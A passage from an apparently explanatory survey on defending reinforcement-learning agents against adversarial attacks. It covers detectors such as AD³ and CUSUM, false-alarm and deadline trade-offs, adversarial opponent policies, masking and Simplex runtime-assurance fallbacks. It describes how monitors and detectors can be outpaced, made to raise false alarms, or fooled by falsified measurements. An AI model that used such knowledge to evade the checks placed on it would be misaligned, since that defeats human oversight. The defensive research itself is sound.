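The ten games may also provide less information than ten independent trials. Tekgul and colleagues used a different random seed for each game, but under UAP-O at ε = 0.02 the undefended agent lost all ten by exactly 20 points (a return of −20 with a standard deviation of zero), which suggests that the games were much alike. AD³ might have performed worse in more varied games.

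### Recovery and suspension together

Tekgul and colleagues present AD³ as a complement to recovery. They call recovery and detection "two orthogonal aspects of defense" and suggest combining them in tasks with a clear bad result. They also consider AD³ and Visual Foresight hard to compare directly, because Visual Foresight evaluates each stack of frames while AD³ evaluates the pattern of a whole episode.

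An alarm also warns the operator that someone may be tampering with the system, a benefit that the losing rate does not measure. The operator can then save the suspect frames, look for the source and take other agents out of service. SA-MDP training gives no such warning, so an operator who saw a normally unbeaten agent lose would not know whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

However, the experiment did not include an agent with both AD³ and a recovery method. The conference slides and Tekgul and colleagues' slides for a talk at TU Delft both recommend the combination, but neither reports a test of it. The published results therefore show that recovery sometimes fails and that AD³ detects attacks on an agent without recovery, but not how the two would work together.

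Tekgul and colleagues do not spell out a procedure, but their proposal implies something like this:

1. Before deployment, the defender switches on the recovery method and lets AD³ learn the normal pattern from the protected agent's clean games.
2. During play, the recovery method corrects each observation or action that it finds suspect.
3. AD³ monitors the actions that the protected agent actually takes.
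4. If AD³ raises an alarm, the defender suspends the game.

The first step is needed because recovery can change the pattern of actions even without an attack. An SA-MDP agent has a different policy from the ordinary DQN agent, so a table learned from one may not fit the other.

Combining Visual Foresight with AD³ should work well when recovery either succeeds or fails completely. Visual Foresight restored a perfect score under FGSM, so the agent's actions were probably close to normal. AD³ might then raise no alarm, and the agent could win. Under OSFW(U), recovery failed and the actions were probably abnormal, so an alarm would stop the episode before the agent lost.

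The decision to stop is harder when the agent recovers only partially. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and an abandoned game 0. With Visual Foresight under UAP-O at ε = 0.01, the agent lost two games in ten. If it won the other eight, playing on was worth an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game. Suspending all ten would have reduced both the losing rate and the average value to zero. Under the stopping rule, the defender should let such an agent continue unless a particular game is going badly.

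Partial recovery can also make the attack harder for AD³ to detect, because the agent takes fewer wrong actions. The agent could then lose narrowly without setting off an alarm. AD³ achieved perfect recall in the Pong experiment with an agent that was losing heavily, and it may not do so with one that loses 19–21.

A better rule would be for the defender to suspend the game only if AD³ has raised an alarm and the agent is falling behind. Tekgul and colleagues' slides describe AD³ as useful when the agent is heading for a loss, which suggests a rule like this. It would save many narrow wins but delay the decision to suspend.

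### An experiment that would test the combination

A proper test needs four conditions: no defence, recovery alone, suspension alone, and both together. All four should use the same attacks and random seeds, and each should also include games without attacks to measure the harm from false alarms.

Because Pong is a simulation, the evaluator can record an alarm and let the game finish to see whether suspending play would have prevented a loss or cut short a win. The same set of games can therefore supply the results for both recovery alone and recovery with suspension.

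The evaluator should report wins, losses and abandoned games separately, along with the score at each alarm, so that readers can apply their own rule for forfeits. Ten games per condition would be too few. An evaluator needs about 75 independent games per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% losing rate from a 5% losing rate at the usual 5% significance level.

### Later tests of combined defences

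Other researchers have since tested several defences together or paired a detector with a response. Pintor and colleagues paired a detector with an emergency stop in a driving experiment, and Xiong and colleagues paired a detector with a repair in their detect-and-denoise method. Neither group tested a repair and a stop together.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* is useful here because it reports collisions as well as reward. A DQN agent chose when a simulated car should change lane, speed up or slow down in two scenarios, motorway driving and merging traffic. The attacker used FGSM. The defence averaged the outputs of three filters at every step and had no detector or option to stop the episode. Each result covers 100 episodes.

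| Condition | Motorway: reward | Motorway: collisions | Merging: reward | Merging: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 3% | 11.93 | 1% |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 50% | 2.90 | 69% |
| Attack, random noise only | 6.57 | 25% | 7.85 | 39% |
| Attack, autoencoder only | 6.94 | 24% | 7.83 | 39% |
| Attack, projection only | 7.15 | 26% | 8.07 | 39% |
| Attack, all three averaged | 18.38 | 9% | 11.49 | 2% |

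The three filters together prevented many more collisions than any one alone. The motorway results also show why outcomes should be measured separately from reward. Each filter alone roughly halved the collision rate but raised the reward by little more than one point, so an evaluator who looked only at reward would have dismissed all three.

These results are good, but they cover only one attack, and the attacker computed its perturbations without taking the filters into account. The rates are also less precise than they appear. The published standard deviation for the 9% collision rate is 0.01, but if each episode is scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation at that rate would be about 0.29. The smaller figure may describe a running average. With 100 episodes, a measured rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 16%.

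*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a larger benchmark, shows that a detector with an automatic repair can fail badly. It compared defences one at a time over 115,200 episodes of driving and of LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. Mohan and Schön also worked on the three-filter defence, but the benchmark does not include it. One defence compared each observation with recent ones and replaced any that looked suspicious with the last observation it had accepted as clean.

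Mohan and colleagues averaged the return over perturbation bounds from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the return without an attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss of performance. On LunarLander, the undefended DQN agent scored 0.79, 0.85 and 0.92 under the three attacks, while the agent with the detector scored about −2.0 under all three. In the driving task, a continuous-control agent scored about 1.0 without a defence and between 0.15 and 0.17 with the detector.

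The scores barely changed from one attack to another, which suggests that the detector, rather than the attacks, lowered them. A lander's height and speed change constantly during a normal descent, so a detector that looks for unusual changes may reject accurate readings. The agent would then steer by an old position while the craft kept falling. Averaging the last three observations without a detector gave the DQN agent scores between 0.81 and 0.89.

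The same detector did almost no harm to the DQN agent in the driving task, where the agent scored 0.98 under every attack. A response that is safe in one task may therefore be unsafe in another. The software can record safety violations and how often episodes end early, but Mohan and colleagues report only returns for these tests, so they do not show how many landers crashed.

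## How early an alarm comes and how often it is false

The detector that harmed Mohan and colleagues' lander probably did so by rejecting accurate observations. A detector can also fail when it correctly detects an attack, if its alarm comes too late for the response to prevent the loss.

### The timing condition

Mitigation can prevent a losing outcome only if:

detection delay + response time < time from the start of the attack to the point of no return

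The response time is the time from the alarm until the mitigation takes effect. It includes the time needed to compute a repair or for an operator to decide. If the agent must still do something after that, such as brake, the point of no return comes earlier.

Suppose a perturbation hides a stopped lorry from a car travelling at 20 metres a second, starting when the lorry is 60 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it reaches the point of no return after 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds. If the brakes take half a second to engage after an alarm, the detector has 1.25 seconds to raise one, which is 12 steps for a car that makes ten decisions a second. The detector would have longer if the car could steer around the lorry in less distance than it needs to stop.

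### The delay built into AD³

AD³ cannot raise an alarm early in an episode. In Pong, it skips the first 400 steps and then checks a window of 200 steps. If r = 0.9 means that the divergence must exceed the threshold on 90% of the window, the earliest possible alarm is at step 580, or step 600 if AD³ waits for the window to end. The agent acts 15 times a second, so the earliest alarm would come about 40 seconds into the game.

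The corresponding settings in Breakout are 60 and 40 steps, so a full window ends at step 100. The shortest attacked episode that Tekgul and colleagues report lasted 112 steps. A program could suspend the game in the remaining 12 steps, or 0.8 seconds, but a person could not decide in that time whether to suspend it.

Tekgul and colleagues do not report how long a lost game of Pong lasts. Each attacked game must have lasted more than 400 steps, and probably at least 580, because AD³ raised an alarm in all of them. A 21–0 defeat in 580 steps would average about 28 steps per point. At 40 steps per point, it would last 840 steps, and the agent would already be 15–0 down if the alarm came at step 600.

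This is early enough for suspension, because the defender can stop the game at any time before the computer scores its 21st point, but it may be too late for recovery. Suppose the agent wins 80% of points once it starts to receive repaired observations. If it is 15–0 down by then, it has to win 21 points before it concedes six more, and its chance of winning the game is about 58%. At 20–0 down, its chance is less than 1%.

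The delay can be longer if the attack starts partway through an episode. Tekgul and colleagues designed AD³ for attacks that run throughout an episode, and the detector's table covers every action since the episode began, so clean actions from before the attack dilute the evidence. Suppose the divergence crosses the threshold only when a quarter of the actions in the table come from the attack. An attack that starts at step 600 reaches that share after 200 steps, but one that starts at step 3,000 takes 1,000 steps, more than a minute of play. A table of only the most recent actions would avoid this problem, but it would vary more by chance and could raise more false alarms.

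### Why faster alarms are less reliable

A detector that raises an alarm on less evidence is faster but more likely to mistake ordinary variation for an attack. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how a "trigger-happy" detector raises too many false alarms, while one set too cautiously takes a long time to detect a real change.

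In the standard problem, a series of measurements follows one distribution, f₀, until an unknown moment and another, f₁, from then on. The usual measure of false alarms is γ, the average number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A percentage would be harder to interpret, because a detector that runs for long enough will almost certainly raise a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) adds that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined if the moment of change is unknown and not random.

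The classic method is CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954 and which Kazari and colleagues adapted for teams of agents. After each measurement, x, it updates a running sum:

W ← max(0, W + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

The detector raises an alarm when the sum W reaches a threshold. In the earlier example, the agent normally follows "up" with "up" 90% of the time and "down" 10% of the time, but chooses them equally often under attack. Each "down" adds log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the sum, and each repeated "up" subtracts 0.59. During an attack, the sum rises by an average of 0.51 per step, which is the KL divergence between the two patterns. Without an attack, it tends to fall by 0.37 per step. Because the sum cannot go below zero, a long period without attacks does not delay detection of a later one.

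In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any detector can be. When γ is large:

worst-case average delay ≥ about ln(γ) / D(f₁ ‖ f₀)

D is the KL divergence per step. "Worst-case" means the average delay for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable measurements before it. Lorden also proved that CUSUM comes close to this limit as γ grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theorem to text from language models and explains that each step after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and that the detector needs ln(γ) nats to raise an alarm.

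If a defender accepts one false alarm per million steps, ln(γ) is 13.8. An attack that supplies 0.05 nats per step then takes about 276 steps to detect, and one that supplies 0.5 nats takes about 28. Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms, or one per thousand steps, only halves these delays to 138 and 14 steps, whereas ten times as much evidence per step cuts the delay to a tenth. A defender who needs a faster alarm therefore often gains more from a better measurement than from a lower threshold.

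The formula also shows how many false alarms a defender must accept to meet a deadline. Suppose an attack on Breakout supplies 0.05 nats per step and the detector has 112 steps to raise an alarm. The average delay can be that short only if γ is at most about e^(0.05 × 112), or 270 steps. Even then, many alarms would come after the deadline, because 112 steps is only the average. At 0.5 nats per step, false alarms could be rare enough to hardly matter.

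In the example with "up" and "down", CUSUM would need about 27 attacked steps to detect the change with one false alarm per million steps. AD³ uses the same kind of evidence but waits at least 580 steps in Pong, however strong the evidence. The comparison favours CUSUM because the example assumes the defender knows exactly how the attack changes the actions, while AD³ requires only knowledge of normal play.

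Lorden's theorem rests on assumptions that attacks on agents do not fully meet. The measurements must be independent, and the distributions before and after the change must stay fixed. But successive frames of a game are closely related, and an attack may affect the agent strongly one moment and hardly at all the next. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe later work that relaxes some of the conditions. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any γ, not just large ones, though still only for independent measurements. In 1998, Lai extended the lower limit to dependent measurements, provided that the average evidence per step settles to a constant. Lorden also considered a defender who knows only the family that f₁ belongs to. In that case, a modified CUSUM that tests many possible changes at once approaches the same limit.

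### What share of alarms are real

Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate looks low. Suppose that 1 episode in 100 is under attack, that the detector catches every attack, and that it raises an alarm in 5% of clean episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are under attack and set off 100 true alarms. The other 9,900 set off 495 false ones. Only 100 of the 595 alarms, or about 17%, are real.

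The table shows how this share changes for a detector that misses no attacks.

| Episodes under attack | Real alarms, if 5% of clean episodes raise one | Real alarms, if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |

The first row resembles a typical experiment, with equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes. Precision measured in such a test does not apply to a system that is rarely attacked. For example, AD³ had perfect precision in Pong, but if the test included only ten clean games, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. At that rate, if 1 game in 100 were under attack, fewer than 4% of its alarms might be real.

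Quickest change detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much later the alarm would come if we moved from the middle column of the table to the last one. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a false alarm in 5% of clean episodes corresponds to one about every 19,500 steps, and a false alarm in 0.1% corresponds to one about every million steps. If each step provides an average of 0.05 nats of evidence of an attack, reducing false alarms this much lengthens the average delay from about 198 steps to 276. The longer delay is acceptable if the point of no return comes 500 steps after the attack starts, but if it comes after 200 steps, the average alarm would be too late.

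Whether 17% is too low depends on how bad a loss is compared with a false alarm. Stopping the warehouse vehicle described earlier was worthwhile even though only 5% of alarms were real, because a collision was far worse than a stop. Suppose a Pong agent wins every clean game and loses every attacked one. In 100 games with one attack, it wins 99 and loses one. A detector that suspends the game at every alarm would prevent the loss but also abandon about five clean games, leaving 94 wins. It is worth using only if a loss is at least about five times as bad as a win is good. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would be worth using even if a loss were only a tenth as bad as a win is good.

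These calculations assume that false alarms happen by chance. An attacker who can provoke them on purpose could make suspension much more costly.

### How many false alarms a response can tolerate

A false alarm does more harm if the response to it is drastic. Xiong and colleagues' defence can tolerate about 50 false flags in a clean episode of 1,000 steps, because it responds to each one only by replacing an observation with a denoised version.

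If the first flag ended the episode instead, and errors were independent, the chance of finishing 1,000 clean steps would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. To let 95% of clean episodes finish, the detector could flag only about one clean step in 19,500. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% by a factor of about 1,000, even though only the response to a flag had changed.

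Xiong and colleagues' results for the one-legged Hopper show that a repair can help even when many alarms are false. Under the opposite attack, the detector for the PPO agent missed almost no perturbed observations, but its F1-score was only 0.82. This implies a precision of about 0.7, meaning that roughly three in ten flagged observations were clean. The agent scored 2,615 with the defence and 271 without it.

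This tolerance depends on how accurate the repair is when nothing is wrong. A denoiser usually returns something close to the true observation, whereas Mohan and colleagues' lander received outdated readings. Long runs of false alarms can also make a repair harmful, because the agent may act for many steps on reconstructions that drift from the truth.

The same detector could trigger suspension only after several flags in a row. Requiring four would add just three steps of delay, and if each clean observation had an independent 5% chance of a flag, a run of four would occur in only about 0.6% of clean 1,000-step episodes. But errors on clean observations are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual movement may trigger flags for as long as it lasts. The attacker in Xiong and colleagues' experiments also attacked only when the robot was vulnerable, and some of those moments may have been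 too short for four flags.

A defender could also use two thresholds, a low one to start repairs and a high one to suspend the episode. Repairs would begin quickly and often, while the episode would be suspended only after stronger evidence. The high threshold must still be low enough that, if repairs fail, the defender can suspend the episode before a loss becomes unavoidable.

### Setting a deadline for detection

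A fixed threshold is a poor compromise when the time available to respond keeps changing. A car's detector can wait for more evidence on an empty road, but not when the car is close to the vehicle in front. Researchers who study cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machines such as cars and drones, have built detectors that adjust to the time left.

*Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) defines the detection deadline as the time by which a detector must discover an attack to avoid its consequences. For example, if the speed sensor of a car on cruise control gives a false low reading, the controller accelerates to compensate, and the detector must discover the attack before the car hits the one in front. Akowuah and Kong argue that a detector cannot minimise both delay and false alarms, and that it should favour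 fast detection when the system is close to danger and fewer false alarms otherwise.

Their detector predicts each sensor reading from earlier ones with a neural network and calculates the residual, r, which is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. It then updates a form of CUSUM:

S ← max(0, S + |r| − λ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. At each step, it subtracts the drift parameter, λ, from the residual before adding the result to S. Suppose the threshold is 10 and an attack produces a residual of 2 at every step. With λ = 1.5, S grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm comes on step 21. With λ = 0.5, S grows by 1.5 per step and the alarm comes on step 7. If the deadline is ten steps away, λ has to be below 1. Lowering λ also makes false alarms more likely, because the detector subtracts less of the ordinary prediction error.

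Akowuah and Kong tested the method on real sensor data from cars. Their network used groups of sensors whose readings normally change together, such as wheel speed, engine speed and engine torque, so a false reading from one would conflict with the others. They report that adjusting λ let the detector meet its deadlines with little effect on the number of missed attacks. Because the data were recorded, the test could measure when an alarm would come but not whether the car would then avoid a crash. They assume the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

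Later detectors vary the length of the window instead. In *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong point out that a fixed window delays every alarm, the same problem AD³ has in short episodes. In *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined an adjustable detector with a program that estimates the deadline as the system runs. They tested it in several simulators and on a small autonomous vehicle.

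If a detector checks for danger at the edge of the safe region, any delay in the response leads to a violation, as *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out. The paper's method therefore checks at the edge of a smaller region inside the safe one. For example, if the speed limit is 100 km/h, an attack can add 2 km/h per step, and the response takes three steps, the detector has to act by 94 km/h. The method is designed to ignore attacks that cannot push the system out of the safe region, so it does not interrupt the task for harmless ones.

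Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate the margin from what the recovery controller can do. They call a state recoverable if some sequence of control commands can bring the system back to a target region without leaving the safe region. At each step, their method calculates how many more steps the system will remain recoverable under the worst combination of noise and control inputs. It then sets the detector's threshold as high as possible while keeping a required number of recoverable steps in reserve. A high threshold reduces false alarms, so the defender accepts more of them only when little time remains to recover.

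Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and recovery always works if it starts before the vehicle is 0.8 metres from the centre. An attack can move the vehicle by up to 0.05 metres per step, and the vehicle's estimated position can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. At an estimated 0.3 metres from the centre, the vehicle may be at 0.4, so an attack could move it to 0.8 in eight steps. At an estimated 0.5 metres, an attack could do so in four. If the defender wants at least five steps in which to start recovery, the detector can be less sensitive at the first position but must become more sensitive before the vehicle reaches the second.

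The calculation needs a trustworthy estimate of the system's state, but an attacker tries to falsify that estimate. In the cruise-control example, suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, its sensor reads 25, and a car 50 metres ahead is travelling at 20. The true time to a collision is 5 seconds, but a deadline based on the sensor would be 10. Xu and colleagues check earlier estimates every few steps and predict forward from those that pass, allowing for the error that builds up. They report better results than existing methods in simulations and on a physical testbed.

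Their guarantee covers systems with known linear dynamics, bounded noise and sensors that measure every part of the state, so it would not transfer directly to an agent that plays from images. With a linear controller, a small false reading causes a small error in the command, so an attacker usually needs large or sustained errors to do serious damage, and these show up in the residuals. A neural network, however, may reverse its action after a change of 0.01 per pixel, which could be smaller than the normal error of a frame predictor. A deadline-based detector for such an agent would probably have to measure the effect on the action, as Visual Foresight does, and adjust its threshold to the time left.

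## Switching inputs or controllers when the task cannot stop

Detecting an attack in time helps only if the system can then do something safe. Abandoning a game of Pong is safe, but in other tasks stopping can cause the loss the defender wants to prevent. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, a car that stops in traffic may cause a collision, and a walking robot that cuts power to its motors will probably fall.

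*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency that shows the problem well, although it involved no attacker. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit and an instructor on the radio warned the pilot, who could not respond. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

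When a task cannot stop immediately, the response to an alarm has to keep the system out of danger until the attack ends or the system reaches a place where it can stop, such as a runway. Some observations may still be false during this time. The response also has to let the system continue after a false alarm, since most alarms are false when attacks are rare. A designer can change the agent's inputs or switch to another controller.

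### Opponents that mislead by their behaviour

One way to change the input is to hide part of it from the agent. The best-known test comes from games between simulated humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat a fixed victim agent by confusing it. The attacker controls only the opponent's movements, which lead the victim's network to choose bad actions even though its observations are accurate.

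In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to prevent it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. An adversarial blocker won 86% by lying on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner fall over without any contact. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone did not make the runner fail. Training this kind of opponent took less than 3% as many steps as training the victim and did not require the victim's weights.

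Gleave and colleagues then masked the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a typical starting position. They also retrained the runner against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| Runner | Losing rate, normal blocker | Losing rate, adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Always masked | 78% | 1% |
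| Retrained against both | 57% | about 10% |

Masking almost eliminated losses to the adversary, but it made the runner much worse against a normal blocker, which it could no longer see and avoid. Retraining is a worse compromise than it looks. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original.

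Permanent masking prevents 85 losses per hundred games against the adversary but adds 31 per hundred against the normal blocker, so it reduces losses overall only if more than about 27% of opponents are adversarial. By the same arithmetic, a runner with a detector could mask selectively, ignoring the blocker's position only when the probability that the blocker is adversarial exceeds that same 27%.

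### Masking after an alarm

*Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023) tested selective masking in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out from the same set of games. The victim is the kicker, and the goalkeeper may be normal or adversarial.

They recorded 500 episodes and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of goalkeeper apart. One version used the kicker's observations, which are 384 numbers describing things such as the goalkeeper's joints and the ball's position. Another used the kicker's activations, the outputs of 128 units in its policy network. The best conventional method, a random forest, was right only about 71% of the time when classifying a single step. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, classified about 98% of whole episodes correctly.

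A defence must act before the episode ends, so the LSTM also gives a score at every step, from 0 for adversarial to 1 for normal. The program averages the last 35 scores. It raises an alarm if the average is below 0.05, classifies the goalkeeper as normal if it is above 0.8, and otherwise treats the result as uncertain. The alarm threshold is strict. If one score is 1 and the other 34 are 0, the average is 0.03 and the alarm sounds, but if two scores are 1, the average is at least 0.06 and it does not. If the program waits until it has 35 scores, it cannot raise an alarm before step 35.

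After an alarm, the program replaces the goalkeeper's current position with the first one observed in that episode. This is less drastic than replacing whole observations, which harmed Mohan and colleagues' lander, because the kicker still receives current information about the ball and its own body.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues tested three kickers against three adversarial and three normal goalkeepers, with 500 episodes for each pairing. The table shows how well the program identified the goalkeeper during play.

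| Classifier input | Goalkeeper | Correct | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Masking raised the kickers' average win rate against the adversaries from 55.3% to 72.1% when the classifier used observations, and to 72.5% when it used activations. The kickers still failed to win about 28% of their games, down from 45%, though some of these games may have been draws.

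Missed attacks can explain only part of the remaining 28%. If the percentages in the table refer to episodes, the observation-based classifier missed 9.6% of attacks. Even if the kicker won none of those games, at least 18% of all games ended without a win despite an alarm. Some alarms may have come too late. Many of the failures may also have been ordinary bad shots, which no defence against an attack would prevent. In Gleave and colleagues' tests of the same game, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30–50% of games.

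Caulfield Curley and colleagues do not report how masking affected the win rate against normal goalkeepers. It probably did little harm with the observation-based classifier, which never mistook a normal goalkeeper for an adversary. The activation-based classifier made this mistake 2.6% of the time. If masking lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points each time, as it does in You Shall Not Pass, these mistakes would lower the overall win rate against normal goalkeepers by about 0.8 percentage points (0.026 × 31).

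That tradeoff is worthwhile if attacks are common, but not if they are rare. If 1 goalkeeper in 100 were adversarial, only about 26% of the activation-based classifier's alarms would be real. Masking after an alarm would then do slightly more harm than good, judging by the 27% threshold from You Shall Not Pass. The experiment also trained the classifier on labelled examples of adversarial play and did not separately test it on unfamiliar kinds of adversary.

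### Switching between learned policies

Masking keeps the same policy and changes its input. Another option is to train a second policy for use during attacks. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) does this for agents that continue to learn while an attacker intermittently perturbs their observations. Its method, MLAH, has a nominal sub-policy for normal conditions, an adversarial sub-policy for attacks, and a master agent that chooses between them.

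The master agent infers an attack from the advantage, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values before and after the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent estimates a return of 10. If it receives a reward of 1 and then estimates 9 more, the advantage is 0. If it receives nothing and then estimates only 6, the advantage is −4. Repeated negative advantages suggest that the observations no longer match reality. The master agent learns which sub-policy earns more reward for each pattern of advantages, without a description of the attack or labelled examples of it.

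The adversarial sub-policy can learn to compensate for a consistent attack. For example, if an attacker always adds 0.2 to the measured angle of a pole, the sub-policy can learn to treat a reading of 0.2 as upright. A single policy would have to compromise between the true and shifted readings, and might do badly with both.

Havens and colleagues first tested the two sub-policies with an oracle, which switched between them using perfect information about whether an attack was under way. They varied how long the attacks lasted and compared this agent with a single-policy one. In one setting, the attack had a 0.5% chance of starting or stopping at each step, so each phase lasted about 200 steps on average. On a scale where 1 is roughly normal performance, the agent with the oracle averaged 0.55 during training with attacks, and the single-policy agent averaged 0.24. In separate evaluations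 without attacks, they scored 0.99 and 0.47. When the attack had a 50% chance of starting or stopping at each step, the training scores were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75.

They then replaced the oracle with the learned master agent in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The attacker perturbed the observations for 5,000 steps, paused for 10,000, and repeated the cycle. The master agent started with two random sub-policies and learned to use different ones during and between attacks, with few exceptions.

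These results show that an agent can infer an attack from its rewards, but they are weak evidence about preventing losses. The perturbations were random noise or a bias, not computed to mislead the policy. Havens and colleagues report returns but not how often the pole fell. They acknowledge that the agent must receive an unexpected reward before it can detect an attack. In Pong, the master agent could learn from a few lost points, but a car whose first bad reward is for a crash would switch too late.

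MLAH also needs accurate rewards during operation, which a deployed agent often lacks. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) classifies MLAH as a training-time defence and proposes a method that adapts the victim's policy to an unknown attacker after training.

### A verified fallback controller

A second learned policy may fail just as the first did. Runtime assurance, a method from control engineering, relies instead on a controller that engineers can verify. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, the system has four parts:

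- The primary controller does the task and may be a learned agent, a conventional program or a person.
- The fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
- The monitor checks whether the system is about to leave that set.
- The switch gives control to the fallback when the monitor finds that it is.

The fallback controller does not have to be able to do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers do not need to provide equivalent functions. For example, Auto GCAS cannot fly a training mission, but it can level the wings and climb.

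A system can obey every safety rule and still be certain to break one soon. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule. But it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the safe set, which contains only the states from which a particular controller can obey the rules indefinitely. The safe set therefore depends on what that controller and the vehicle can do.

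*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a choice between two actions:

- Use the primary controller's action if the predicted next state is in the safe set.
- Otherwise, use the fallback controller's action.

If the system starts in the safe set, this rule keeps it there. The rule allows an action from the primary controller only if the next state is in the set, and the fallback controller's actions keep the system in the set by definition. This holds however the primary controller chooses its actions, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands, but it requires an accurate prediction of the next state.

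Suppose a drone is descending at 8 metres per second and the fallback can slow it by 4 metres per second squared. The drone needs 8²/(2 × 4), or 8 metres, to stop. The monitor checks every half second, during which the drone descends 4 metres.

At a height of 14 metres, the primary controller commands the drone to keep descending at the same speed. This would bring the drone to 10 metres, which leaves enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. At 10 metres, another such step would bring the drone to 6 metres, which is too low to stop, so the fallback takes over and stops the drone 2 metres above the ground.

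A monitor that checked only whether the drone was about to hit the ground would let it descend to 6 metres and then 2 metres. The fallback would take over at 2 metres, and the drone would still hit the ground at about 7 metres a second. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a crash.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, or check whether a state belongs to it as the system runs by simulating the fallback from the predicted next state. The exact set is often hard to find. If the estimate is too large, the switch may come too late, and if it is too small, the fallback interrupts safe behaviour. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of the states from which the fallback can recover as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The switch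 must also return control to the primary controller once the danger has passed, or a single alarm would effectively end the task.

A system can also avoid every immediate danger and still fail later. A drone that repeatedly retreats from obstacles, for instance, may run out of power before it can land. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime assurance for vehicles deals with immediate dangers such as collisions. The paper's framework adds checks on whether the vehicle could still complete its mission within its remaining budget after following a command.

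Unlike the detectors described so far, a Simplex monitor responds to danger, whatever its cause. It ignores harmless attacks and acts on faults and bad decisions even when there is no attacker. But its guarantee assumes accurate information about the system's state, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) notes that existing guarantees do not cover an attacker who falsifies the monitor's measurements.

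### A learned fallback controller

Verifying a fallback requires a good model of the system. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called AdvEx-RL that learns the fallback instead:

1. An adversary policy learns to break safety rules as often as possible. It also learns a function, Q_adv(s, a), that estimates the future cost of safety violations after taking action a in state s.
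2. A safety policy learns to act as differently as possible from the adversary and to move to states with a lower expected cost.
3. During operation, a separate task policy proposes each action. If Q_adv for that action is above a threshold, the safety policy chooses the action instead.

For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the task policy proposes an action with an estimated cost of 0.5, the safety policy takes over for that step. The right threshold depends on the environment, so the designer has to find it by testing.

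Rahman and colleagues give a proof that the probability of a violation falls as the safety policy differs more from the adversary. But the proof assumes that the agent can reach a safe neighbouring state from every state, and the car two feet from the wall cannot. The threshold therefore has to trigger the switch while a safe state is still within reach, and there is no verified safe set to show when that is.

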